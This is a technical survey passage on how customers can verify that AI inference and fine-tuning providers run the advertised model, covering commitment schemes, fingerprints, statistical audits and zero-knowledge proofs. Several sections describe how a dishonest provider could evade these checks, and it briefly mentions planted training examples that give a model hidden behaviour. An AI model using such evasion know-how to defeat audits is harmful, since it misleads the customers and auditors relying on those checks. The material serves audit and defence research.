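TensorCommitments, the scheme by Baser and colleagues, uses polynomials instead of hashes. The provider finds a polynomial $f$ that passes through all the numbers in a tensor. It has several variables, which represent the tensor's dimensions, such as layer and token. The provider then evaluates $f$ at a secret point, using public parameters that let it do this without learning the point. The result is a 48-byte commitment, whatever the size of the tensor.

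To show that the number at position $(\omega_1,\dots,\omega_m)$ is $y$, the provider uses a fact about polynomials. The difference $f-y$ can be written in the form

$$f(X_1,\dots,X_m)-y=\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i\,(X_i-\omega_i)$$

only if $f$ equals $y$ at that position. The provider commits to the polynomials $q_i$, and the verifier checks the equation at the secret point. A tree of these commitments, which Baser and colleagues call a Terkle tree, links all the tensors to one root. Whoever creates the public parameters has to destroy the secret point, because a provider who knew it could open a commitment to false values.

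For a 512-token inference with Llama 2 13B, the two sides exchange:

| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Root | 48 |
| Path from the root to the opened number | 768 |
| Claimed number | 32 |
| Seed that determines the random positions | 32 |
| Total | 880 |

The provider spends 98.6 milliseconds on the evidence, or 0.97% of the 10.2-second inference time. On three newer models, the overhead was between 0.39% and 0.93%. The verifier takes 12 milliseconds and needs the model's weights but no GPU.

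Baser and colleagues divide the 880 bytes by 512 tokens and report about 2 bytes per token. This is a fair measure of the commitment and its opening, but not of the traffic in a complete check. It leaves out the data for the arithmetic check, in which the verifier recomputes an opened number from its inputs. The provider sends those inputs as the coefficients of a polynomial, at 32 bytes each if they are ordinary elements of the field. The model has a width of 5,120, so the inputs to one number in a feed-forward block come to about 164 KB. An attention output at the end of the text depends on all 512 tokens, so its inputs come to about 84 MB.

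Verification was reportedly 1,416 times as fast as with a Merkle tree, but that tree had 64 branches at every node, so each opening needed 63 neighbouring hashes per level. An ordinary tree with two branches per node needs only 24 hashes for the same 16.8 million items, which take up 768 bytes, the same as the path in the table. The polynomials also let the verifier check some sums of tensors directly from their commitments.

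In tests of cost-cutting, the scheme detected 99% of cases in which the provider skipped layers, 92% in which it used low-rank approximations, and 90% in which it used 4-bit arithmetic. The chance of detection depends on two random choices. If the verifier picks a given layer with probability $p$ and then opens $k$ numbers in it, and a share $\rho$ of that layer's numbers is false by more than the tolerance, it catches the provider with probability of at least about

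$$p\,[1-(1-\rho)^k]$$

If the only false numbers are in that layer, opening more numbers cannot raise the chance above $p$. With $p=0.5$, $\rho=0.01$ and $k=100$, the chance is 32%.

### Checking a fine-tuning run

AFTUNE, the system by Jin and colleagues, uses recordings and spot checks to check fine-tuning as well as inference. In fine-tuning, a customer pays a provider to train an existing model further on the customer's data. A dishonest provider could skip some of the training or add examples that give the model a hidden behaviour.

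AFTUNE divides the run into a grid, with layers along one side and training steps along the other. One cell might cover four layers for eight steps. The provider records and hashes the activations at the edges of the cell, along with the gradients, which training uses to update the weights. It also records the weights and the optimiser's internal state before and after those eight steps. An enclave at the provider can then repeat that cell without holding the whole model.

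With cells of this size, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples took 76.1 seconds instead of 62.8, an increase of 21%, and produced 146 GB of records. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B took 19% longer and produced 214 GB. Hashing took up much of the added time, because the GPU has to stop training until the hashing finishes. Jin and colleagues shorten the pause by splitting each tensor into chunks that the GPU hashes in parallel. For Llama, using LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices, reduced the overhead to 16% or 17%. It still produced about 115 GB of records, because the activations and gradients are as large as before.

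Checking one cell of the Llama run took 48 seconds in the enclave, plus up to 15 seconds to rebuild its starting state. With 16 examples per step, the run has 128 cells and covers little more than a minute of training, but checking every cell one after another would take at least 1.7 hours. Checking ten random cells takes about eight minutes, plus any rebuilding. If about a tenth of the cells are false, checking ten catches the provider roughly two times in three.

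Random checks are poor at finding a few planted examples, which may affect only one training step. Jin and colleagues recommend checking the first block of layers at every step, because the training data enters there. For this run, that means 16 cells. The existence of commitments does not prove that any training took place, although Jin and colleagues argue that it does. A provider can hash invented numbers as easily as real ones, and only opening the commitments would reveal the difference.

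### False traces that are mostly consistent

If a trace starts from the right prompt and every step follows exactly from the one before, it is the genuine trace. A false trace must therefore contain a wrong step, but it may contain only one. Suppose a provider changes the output of layer 3 and runs the remaining 29 layers correctly. Every later activation may differ from those of an honest run, but only layer 3 of the 32 fails the check, so $f$ is 1/32.

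Anchuri and colleagues point out that if a provider changes just one activation in a layer of $N$, a random path includes it with probability $1/N$. With 4,096 activations in the layer, the verifier would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance of catching the change. At 3.4 MB each, these paths would total almost 10 GB, though overlaps between them would reduce this. The provider still runs nearly the whole model, so it saves almost no computation, but it may be able to change the answer. Anchuri and colleagues regard full protection for language models as an open problem.

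They did try to forge traces. In one attack on Llama-2-7B's chat version, they swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and searched for early activations that would produce the swapped scores. The forged activations differed from the honest ones by an average of at least 0.031 on every path. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the true model computed most of the trace from the altered activations. Those later steps would pass the verifier's check, so the verifier would catch the forgery only by opening the place where the attacker made the change.

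Checking whole layers makes a single altered activation easier to find, but the change can still fall within the tolerance. For example, a tensor with 500 tokens and 4,096 activations per token, all of about size 1, has an L2 norm of about 1,431, so a relative L2 tolerance of 1% allows a total deviation of 14.3. A provider could shift one activation by 14 times its normal size and still pass. A verifier can detect such a shift by also limiting the largest deviation of any single activation.

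Refereed delegation between two providers can find even a single false activation if one of them is honest. The version by Anchuri and colleagues repeatedly halves the disputed part of the trace, which takes about 26 rounds for 50 million activations.

A predictable verifier is easier to evade. Baser and colleagues rank layers by how strongly they expect changes in them to affect the output, and the verifier can check either the highest-ranked layers or a random choice. They tested both rules against a provider who knew which was in use. When the verifier always checked the highest-ranked layers, the provider changed other layers and escaped detection every time, although only 3.98% of the changes altered the output. With random choice, 19.82% of the changes escaped, and 10.62% of all attempts both escaped and altered the output. The fixed rule therefore let through fewer changes that altered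 the output, but it is a poor choice against a provider who is cutting costs, since the provider can degrade the unchecked layers on every request without risk. Mixing the two rules gives every layer some chance of being checked, as long as the verifier is able to check any one of them.

As with full recordings, none of these checks can detect that a cheaper model drafted a reply, so the verifier still has to check separately how the tokens were chosen.

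### Keeping the trace until the challenge

The verifier stores only the root, but the provider must keep everything it might have to reveal. At 32 bytes each, the roots for a million replies take up 32 MB. The inference records in AFTUNE typically take up 1 to 5 MB per request, or 1 to 5 TB for a million short requests. TensorCommitments covers the output of every block of layers. For Llama 2 13B, at two bytes per number, those outputs take up 0.41 MB per token, or 210 TB for a million inferences of 512 tokens. Baser and colleagues list a much higher 33.1 MiB per token, but the provider cannot be copying that much, because almost 18 GB per inference could not leave the GPU in the 7.1 milliseconds they report.

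A provider can save space by storing less and recomputing the rest when challenged, but the recomputed tensors must match the committed hashes bit for bit. AFTUNE does this for fine-tuning by saving the weights only at intervals. One of the four models tested had layers whose operations were not repeatable, so Jin and colleagues put those layers in separate blocks and saved their state every time.

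A quick challenge reduces storage the most, because the provider can delete the trace as soon as it has answered. Many cryptographic protocols avoid waiting for the verifier by calculating the challenge from the commitment itself, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. This is risky for spot checks because the provider can see the challenge before it sends anything. If the challenge would expose a false part of the trace, the provider can keep changing an unimportant number, which gives a new root and a new challenge, until the challenge misses the false part. A false trace with a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing would pass after about 1,000 attempts on average, and each attempt might take only a few hashes. Anchuri and colleagues have not yet found a secure version of their scheme that works without the verifier's participation.

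## Fingerprints that identify a model

All the methods so far, except the audit at temperature 0, need something from the provider, such as a seed, a hash or a recording. A customer whose provider supplies none of these can still test which model the service appears to run. The test relies on features that researchers also call a fingerprint. A model fingerprint identifies a model from its weights, activations or answers, whereas an activation fingerprint such as TOPLOC's is used to check the computation behind one particular reply.

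Identifying the model is only weak evidence of how any single reply was produced, since a provider can switch models between requests or take shortcuts while running the right one. Zhang and colleagues, who audited the unofficial resellers, warn that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity, not proof, and that an endpoint that passes once may serve a different model later.

A customer can learn more from a failed test. If the replies clearly do not fit the advertised model, the provider did not compute every reply as promised, but the test cannot show which ones were wrong or why. A verifier who has checked one reply against the advertised weights knows which model computed that reply, but nothing about the others.

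### Tracing a model's origin

Companies that release their model weights, or lose control of them, want to recognise copies. A 32-byte hash can identify an exact copy, but people who take a model usually alter it, so a fingerprint that identifies the original model has to still work after fine-tuning, quantization and pruning (the removal of parts of the network).

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, propose a fingerprint called TrFP, which describes how much each layer changes the activations. The owner runs 200 secret texts through the model and takes the last token's vector $h^{(l)}$ at every layer $l$. For each text and layer, TrFP stores three numbers. One is the size of the layer's change relative to its input:

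$$\rho^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert h^{(l+1)}-h^{(l)}\rVert_2}{\lVert h^{(l)}\rVert_2}$$

The other two measurements are the difference between this value and the previous layer's, and the total distance the vector has moved from its starting point. All three depend only on lengths, so a thief cannot disguise the model by shuffling the order of its internal dimensions. The owner puts the numbers on a common scale, compares two models by cosine similarity, and counts a score of 0.5 or more as a match.

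The TrFP fingerprint of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, contains 32 × 200 × 3 = 19,200 numbers and takes up 76,800 bytes. Tang and colleagues compared TrFP's size and accuracy with those of five other methods. They measured accuracy on 14 source models and up to 56 candidates in seven families.

| Method | Based on | Llama 2 7B | Kimi K2, 1,043B | Related pairs matched | Unrelated pairs rejected |
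|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREF | activations | 0.0076 MiB | 0.0076 MiB | 100% | 2.1% |
| TrFP | activations | 0.073 MiB | 0.14 MiB | 100% | 100% |
| AttnDiff | attention patterns | 0.70 MiB | 2.7 MiB | 100% | 28.6% |
| REEF | activations | 3.1 MiB | 5.5 MiB | 100% | 0% |
| ICS | combinations of weights | 384 MiB | 384 MiB | 93.9% | 100% |
| PCS | all the weights | 26,703 MiB | 3,978,749 MiB | 91.7% | 100% |

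(A MiB is 1,048,576 bytes.) PCS takes so much space because it compares the weights directly and has to store all of them. The other methods store summaries that grow slowly or not at all with the model's size, and the owner needs only one per model. The 76,800 bytes that TrFP stores for Llama 2 7B would hold TOPLOC fingerprints for about 9,500 tokens.

The smallest fingerprint, CREF, accepted nearly every unrelated model as a match. CREF, REEF and AttnDiff share a similarity measure that overstates resemblance when the vectors are long and the samples are few. For two sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 entries each, it gave 0.976 out of 1. Correcting this error reduced the score to 0.001, but seven unrelated language models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80, probably because training on similar text leads to similar activations. The fixed threshold of 0.5 may also favor TrFP. AttnDiff's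 related pairs averaged 0.99 and its unrelated pairs 0.75, so a higher threshold could have separated them better.

These fingerprints tolerate changes to the model, so they are poor at checking a provider. Under TrFP, quantized copies had an average similarity of 0.88 to their originals. A 1.3-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama 2 7B also had an average similarity of 0.88 to Llama 2 7B. A provider could therefore serve a model less than a fifth of the advertised size and still match. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that auditing a service has the opposite aim to tracing a model's origin, because an audit should detect such changes.

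Tang and colleagues tested whether a thief could avoid a match by fine-tuning models to lower their similarity. The similarity fell towards −1 on the attacker's own test texts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret ones. They did not test whether a dishonest provider could create a false match. TrFP also needs access to activations, so it suits an auditor who has the suspect model's files, not a customer who sees only text.

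### Inputs that react to changed weights

*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) was an early attempt to detect any change to a remote model. In its scenario, a customer uploads an image classifier to a cloud service and later wants to know whether the service still runs it unaltered. The customer has the original model, so they can compute the correct answers in advance.

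If someone changes the weights from $W$ to $W+\Delta w$, the best test image is the one whose output changes most. The customer does not know $\Delta w$, but for a small change the difference in output is roughly the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, multiplied by $\Delta w$. The method therefore searches for an image with a large gradient:

$$v=\arg\max_x \left\lVert\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x\in[p,q]^m,\ \ \lVert x-v_0\rVert\le\epsilon$$

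Here $f$ is the model's output and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of the entries. The first constraint keeps the $m$ pixel values in the valid range, and the second keeps the image close to an ordinary photograph $v_0$, so that the provider does not recognise it as a test. The search starts from $v_0$ and adjusts the pixels step by step, taking 3.2 seconds per image. An image cannot reveal changes to weights attached to a neuron it leaves inactive, so the customer picks a set of images that together activate as many neurons as possible.

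Three images were enough to detect deliberate tampering, such as a hidden trigger that made a face classifier misidentify people, at least 99.99% of the time. Compression was harder to detect, with a miss rate of 49% using one image and 0.04% using eight. In a separate, less favourable comparison in the same paper, a 0.1% miss rate required 18 of these images, compared with 189 ordinary photographs.

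He et al. guarantee no false alarms, assuming that an unchanged network always gives the same answer. That assumption was reasonable for the top label of a small image classifier, but rounding alone can change a language model's long replies. The search for test inputs also relies on changing them by tiny amounts, which is possible with pixels but not directly with words.

### Comparing replies with a reference model

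Language models usually choose tokens at random, so an auditor cannot check a service's reply against a single correct one. Statistical tests instead compare the distribution of the service's replies with that of a trusted copy of the model. The test Gao and colleagues used in their 2024 survey collects several replies to each prompt from both sources and counts the positions at which two replies have the same character. If both sources run the same model in the same way, replies from different sources should agree about as often as replies from the same source.

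Zhu and colleagues need only one reply from the service per prompt. The auditor generates 100 more replies to that prompt with a local copy of the advertised model and scores all 101 by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens their tokens usually appear. The rank of the service's reply is the share of local replies with a lower score, from 0 to 1. A single rank means little, but over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the service is running the advertised model. A cluster near either end suggests a different model.

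The researchers used 100 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, varied the share of substituted replies from none to all, and averaged the detection rates. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies of three small models. For 8-bit copies, it was 13% for one model and 5% for the other two, the same as the false-alarm rate. The older test also detected 8-bit copies poorly, and it flagged one real service mainly because the service's replies lacked a leading space.

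Both tests assume that the auditor knows how the provider samples. Honest providers use different temperatures, default prompts and penalties for repeated words, often without documenting them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for this by looking for individual replies that stand out from the rest of a batch. They score each reply by how surprising its tokens are to the advertised model:

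$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives token $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that $s_t$ would have if the model had chosen the token. The auditor adjusts one temperature for the whole batch until the scores are centred on zero, which compensates for settings that affect every reply. It then counts the replies with $z$ above 3. It sets the limit for this count by simulating audits of the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

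The table shows how often the test detected a provider that advertised Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for 10% of requests. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Substitute | Short, 200 requests | Short, 400 requests | Long, 200 requests | Long, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, third-party provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
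| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With short replies, a provider passes the test if at most seven of its 200 replies look unusual, even if about 20 of them (10%) came from another model. This is why the previous release of the same model is hard to detect. Even when the developer's version of that release produced 25% of the replies, the test caught it in at most 7% of audits with long replies.

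An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in charges and took two to eight minutes of GPU time. On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When the researchers calibrated adapted versions of the two earlier tests on the same range of honest settings, neither detected 10% substitution with 200 requests.

The broad definition of honesty makes the test poor at detecting quantization. Mei and colleagues count 8-bit weights as honest service, and some of their calibration runs use quantized weights. Three endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B in 4-bit form failed in at most 0.3% of audits. A customer who paid for 16-bit weights would need a different test, such as DiFR's check of tokens at temperature 0.

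### Recognised tests and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues point out that a provider can recognise test questions by comparing incoming prompts with public benchmarks, then use the genuine model only for those. Asking a model its name is even easier to defeat. A hidden instruction to call itself Llama made the test fail for most models, and even without that instruction, models rarely gave their size or precision correctly.

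A provider can also substitute another model for a random share of requests. Cai and colleagues applied the test from Gao and colleagues to two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. When 8-bit copies produced 20% of the replies, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, work out how many queries partial substitution costs the auditor. Their method, IRIS, asks for random digits or coin flips, because models have different biases when they try to be random. It needs sample replies from a trusted endpoint but no weights, so it also works for closed models. A classifier marks a reply as a "tell" if it looks unlike the advertised model's. If the provider substitutes a share $\epsilon$ of requests, and a share $q$ of the substitute's replies are tells, the number of queries needed to see at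 least one tell with probability $1-\delta$ is

$$m=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}\right\rceil$$

If a substituted answer contains a tell half the time ($q=0.5$) and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing the cheat, the auditor needs 60 queries when the provider substitutes 10% of requests and 600 when it substitutes 1%. These counts hold only if the genuine model almost never produces a tell. Otherwise the auditor has to detect a small rise in the frequency of tells, and the number of queries grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of requests substituted. A share ten times smaller then requires a hundred times as many queries.

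The researchers simulated this with real replies from 17 models. With 80 queries, a test of the second kind detected 11% of cases when the substitution rate was 5%, 30% at a rate of 10%, 67% at 20% and 85% at 30%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, including some close relatives such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, because the method could not separate them well enough.

To keep false alarms to 5%, an auditor must show that the genuine model produces tells rarely enough. This requires at least 1,000 reference replies for a test with 16 queries, and 3,000 for one with 50. A detected difference does not necessarily mean fraud. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that hosted the same open model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute these differences to quantization and different kernels.

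### Hiding tests in ordinary traffic

Few customers ask for strings of random digits, so a provider could learn to recognise such a test. The usual solution is to make tests look like normal use. Zhu et al. and Mei et al. both use prompts from real conversations and send each one only once, since repeated prompts could also reveal an audit. The auditor would also need ordinary accounts, because the provider could otherwise identify the auditor from its account.

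Ordinary prompts usually reveal less per query than specially designed ones. In the 2019 experiments, reducing the miss rate for a compressed classifier to 1% took 126 ordinary images but only 8 sensitive ones. The auditor also needs a trusted model for comparison, because a fresh prompt has no stored answer. Zhu and colleagues' test requires 10,000 local replies for 100 hidden queries. API-TAIL avoids generating these by scoring each purchased reply once, and a customer could in principle apply it to replies already bought for other purposes. Both tests need the advertised model's weights, so neither can be used on closed models.

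Hidden tests can limit how much a provider gains from random substitution. A provider that uses a substitute model for 5% of requests saves at most about 5% of its computing costs, if requests are of similar size. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the substitute at this rate, API-TAIL detected it with 400 requests in 49% of audits with short replies and 92% with long ones.

Zhu and colleagues note that a provider that knows the test could send the genuine model the prompts likely to produce unusual ranks. They have not tested their method against this. The provider could then use the cheaper model for prompts on which the two models produce similar text. It could also train the cheaper model to imitate the advertised model's fingerprint, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin say an attack called GhostPrint has already done.

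## How a zero-knowledge proof of a forward pass is built

A cryptographic proof lets a customer who has neither the weights nor a GPU check a single reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve. The provider commits to its model once, then proves that each response came from that model. Song's FlashProve-Next is a separate system. Such proofs combine several older techniques, most of which are simple enough to try with small numbers.

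### The claim

The provider claims to know weights $W$ that match the public commitment $C_W$ and that produce the reply $y$ when the network runs on the prompt $x$. To prove this, the provider writes the network as a long list of equations, such as "this activation is the sum of these products", and fills in every intermediate number. It then convinces the verifier that all the equations hold, without sending the numbers.

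In Sable, the claim that Solberg proves also covers the sampling settings, a number the customer picks to fix the seed, and the rule for when a reply ends. Without the ending rule, a provider could cut a reply short and still prove that the shortened text was valid. Because the claim covers the choice of tokens, a cheaper model's draft passes only if it exactly matches the text the promised model would have produced.

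The provider can prove one prefill pass over the prompt and the finished reply instead of hundreds of decode passes, because in exact integer arithmetic both give the same numbers. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 500, Sable proves one pass over 1,499 positions (the last token is not an input) and 500 choices of token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also certifies the finished sequence. It explains that proving the generation loop itself would require either a list of equations that grows with the square of the text's length or a computationally heavy model of the computer's memory.

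A proof system is complete if an honest provider's proof passes, and sound if a false claim passes only with negligible probability. It is zero-knowledge if the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Cryptographers establish zero knowledge by describing a simulator, a program that imitates proofs without the weights but is allowed to choose the verifier's random questions. If nobody can distinguish the imitations from real proofs, real proofs cannot contain usable information about the weights. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) requires all three properties. Sable is not zero-knowledge, so Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are public.

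### Arithmetic with remainders

These proofs use a finite field, which in the simplest case is the set of whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ with arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, as in TOPLOC's polynomials. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 50 = 9 and 2 × 51 = 1, so dividing by 2 means multiplying by its inverse, 51. Every number except 0 has an inverse, so division is exact and no result needs rounding.

Soundness comes from the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ over a field agree at no more than $d$ points. If a verifier compares them at one random point in a field with $|\mathbb{F}|$ elements, it misses the difference with probability at most $d/|\mathbb{F}|$.

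Solberg uses the prime $2^{31}-2^{24}+1$, or 2,130,706,433, because numbers below it fit in 32 bits and computers can multiply them quickly. But if the verifier drew its random numbers from this range, a false proof would have about a one in two billion chance of passing a check, and a provider that can make billions of attempts would eventually succeed. Sable therefore draws them from larger fields built from this one. For most checks, it uses a field with about $2^{124}$ elements, each made of four numbers below the prime.

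### Freivalds' check

Most of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product without repeating it. To test whether $C=AB$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. Suppose

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

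where the 51 should be 50. With $r=(2,3)$, the verifier gets $Br=(28,38)$ and then $A(Br)=(104,236)$, but $Cr=(104,239)$. The second entries differ, so the verifier rejects the product. The error of 1 shows up multiplied by the second entry of $r$, so it would have escaped only if that entry had been 0. In a field with $p$ elements, a wrong product passes for at most one random vector in $p$.

Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns the ordinary way takes 69 billion multiplications, while checking the result with Freivalds' method takes 50 million. But the verifier still has to read both matrices, one of which usually contains the model's weights. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, and customers of an open model may not want to download them.

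### The sumcheck protocol

Sumcheck goes further than Freivalds' check by reducing a claim about whole matrices to a claim about two numbers. It does this by folding, which splits a list into a first half $u$ and a second half $v$, takes a random number $r$, and computes $(1-r)u+rv$, a list half as long. Twelve folds, using random numbers $r_1,\dots,r_{12}$, reduce 4,096 entries to one number. This number is the value of the list's multilinear extension at the point $(r_1,\dots,r_{12})$, which mathematicians write with a tilde. Two different lists almost never fold to the same number when the same random numbers are used.

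Folding both the rows and the columns of $C$ gives a single number, $\tilde C(r_x,r_y)$. If $C=AB$, then folding the rows of $A$ and the columns of $B$ with the same random numbers leaves one row and one column whose dot product equals it:

$$\tilde C(r_x,r_y)=\sum_k \tilde A(r_x,k)\,\tilde B(k,r_y)$$

The provider now has to prove the value of this dot product. Each round of the protocol halves the two lists:

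1. The provider folds both lists using an unknown $X$ in place of a random number, and sends their dot product, a polynomial $g(X)$ of degree 2.
2. The verifier checks that $g(0)+g(1)$ equals the claimed total. Setting $X$ to 0 selects the first halves of the lists, and setting it to 1 selects the second halves.
3. The verifier picks a random $r$. The new claim is that the dot product of the lists folded with $r$ is $g(r)$.

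Take the lists $a=(1,3,2,5)$ and $b=(2,1,4,3)$, whose dot product is 28, and work modulo 101. Folding with $X$ turns $a$ into $(1+X,\ 3+2X)$ and $b$ into $(2+2X,\ 1+2X)$, so the provider sends

$$g_1(X)=(1+X)(2+2X)+(3+2X)(1+2X)=5+12X+6X^2$$

The verifier checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=5+23=28$ and picks $r_1=4$. The new claim is $g_1(4)=149\equiv 48$, and the folded lists are $(5,11)$ and $(10,9)$. In the second round the provider sends

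$$g_2(X)=(5+6X)(10-X)=50+55X-6X^2$$

The verifier checks that $g_2(0)+g_2(1)=50+99=149\equiv 48$ and picks $r_2=3$, which gives $g_2(3)=161\equiv 60$. The lists have now shrunk to the single numbers 23 and 7, and $23\times 7=161\equiv 60$, as claimed.

Now suppose the provider claims a total of 30. The true $g_1$ would fail the check, so it has to send a different polynomial, such as $6+12X+6X^2$. At $r_1=4$ this gives 49 instead of 48, which leaves the provider with another false claim to defend in the next round. It escapes only if the verifier happens to pick a point where the false polynomial meets the true one, and there are at most two of those. With $n$ rounds and polynomials of degree at most $d$, a false total survives with probability at most

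$$\frac{nd}{|\mathbb{F}|}$$

In the example this is 4/101, or about 4%. For lists of 4,096 entries and Sable's field of 2<sup>124</sup> elements, it is 24/2<sup>124</sup>, or about 2<sup>-119</sup>.

The messages are short, totaling 576 bytes for twelve rounds with three 16-byte coefficients each. Proving a large product this way also takes the provider far fewer operations than computing it, because each fold passes over the matrices without multiplying them together. The verifier is left with two numbers it cannot check yet, the 23 and the 7 in the example. In a language model, one comes from folding the activations and the other from folding the weights.

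### Looking up the awkward functions

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications well, but softmax, the formula that turns attention scores into proportions, also needs exponentials. Normalization, which rescales each vector, needs square roots and division, and the feed-forward block contains a curved activation function. Proof systems usually replace these functions with tables of precomputed answers. Wang's tables have 65,536 entries each. For some divisions, Wang instead has the provider supply the quotient, and the proof checks that multiplying it by the divisor gives the original number.

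The provider then has to prove that every input and output it used appears in the table. LogUp, the method Solberg uses, turns this into an equation between fractions. If the provider looked up the values $a_1,\dots,a_N$, and $m(v)$ is the number of times it used the table entry $v$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{Z-a_i}=\sum_{v\in T}\frac{m(v)}{Z-v}$$

For example, a table of powers of two might have the rows (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 8). The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 10, and each row is combined into one number by adding ten times the output to the input, which gives 10, 21, 42 and 83. If the provider looks up the inputs 2, 0 and 2, its values are 42, 10 and 42, and it reports that it used 10 once and 42 twice. With $Z=12$, again modulo 101, the fraction for 42 is 37 and the fraction for 10 is 51. Both sides of the equation add up to 125, which is 24 modulo 101.

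If a provider falsely gives 5 as the answer for one of the 2s, one 42 becomes a 52. The fraction for 52 is 53, so the left side becomes 40 while the right side stays at 24. The provider could try to repair the equation by changing the counts, but it has to commit to them before it learns $Z$.

The identity works only if there are fewer than $p$ lookups. If the provider uses the same false value $p$ times, its fractions add up to $p/(Z-a)$, which is 0 modulo $p$, and the false value disappears from the equation. Proofs that use small primes can exceed this limit. A Sable proof for 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model makes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times $p$, so Solberg divides them into groups of at most $2^{30}$, each with its own counts.

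The provider can also use a table to prove that a number lies within a certain range, which is how Sable handles rounding. To show that $c$ is $a/16$ rounded to the nearest whole number, the provider looks up $a+8-16c$ in a list of the numbers from 0 to 15. For $a=1{,}000$, the correct answer of 63 gives 0, which is in the list, while 62 gives 16 and 64 gives −16, which are not.

Sable proves a softmax by combining these tools. The provider names the largest score in a row and shows that it is one of the scores. It subtracts every score from this maximum and looks up the differences in a table of exponentials. The table has no negative inputs, so the lookup fails if any score exceeds the claimed maximum. The provider then adds up the exponentials and divides using a table of reciprocals. Greedy decoding needs a similar proof, which range-checks the difference between the chosen token's score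 and every other score across the 152,064 entries in Qwen2.5-32B's vocabulary.

In Sable, each rounded output of a matrix product requires at least one extra committed number and two lookups. A product with 4,096 rows and columns therefore needs about 34 million lookups, while its sumcheck messages take up only 576 bytes. Researchers therefore work hard to reduce the overhead of the non-linear steps. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), for example, does this by merging constraints.

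### From the reply back to the prompt

The provider builds the proof backwards through the network. The verifier knows the reply, so the proof starts from the rule that chose its tokens, which leads to a claim about the folded scores. The scores are the product of the last hidden states and an output matrix, so a sumcheck replaces this claim with one about the folded hidden states and one about the folded matrix. The provider leaves the matrix claim for later and works back from the hidden-state claim through the last layer's feed-forward block, its attention, and then the layer below.

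The proof can produce more than one claim about the same tensor. For example, a layer's input enters the attention block and is also added to that block's output. The verifier adds these claims together with random weights, and another sumcheck reduces the sum to a claim at a single point. At the bottom of the network, the claim is about the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. The verifier knows the tokens, so this becomes a claim about the model's committed table of token vectors.

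The backward pass is a version of the GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum, who designed it for any computation arranged in layers. In the protocol's pure form, the provider commits only to the inputs. In Sable, the provider also commits to many of the intermediate numbers because the lookups need them. The provider makes one pass forwards to compute and commit to these numbers, and another backwards to prove the claims.

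Wang instead proves each layer separately. Each proof includes commitments to the layer's input and output, and the verifier checks that each output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. Different machines can then prove different layers, and each needs enough memory for only one layer. The errors of the separate proofs add up, but Wang puts the total for 32 layers at about 3 × 10<sup>-37</sup>. The verifier has to check every layer to get that guarantee.

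### Committing to a polynomial

Only claims of the form "this committed list folds to 23 at this point" remain to be proved. A polynomial commitment lets the provider prove such a claim without revealing the list. The commitments that Baser and colleagues use to open single activations belong to the same family. There are two main ways to build a polynomial commitment, and the choice largely determines the size of the proof.

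Wang's system uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together and multiplied by numbers, though nobody knows an efficient way to undo the multiplication. The provider multiplies each number in the list by a different public point and adds the results into a single point of about 32 bytes. To prove what the list folds to, it repeatedly halves the list and sends two points per round. A list of a million numbers takes 20 rounds, or 1,280 bytes. Because the size grows so slowly, Wang's proof for half a layer takes under 4 KB. But arithmetic on curves is slow and needs numbers of around 256 bits, and a large quantum computer could forge the proofs.

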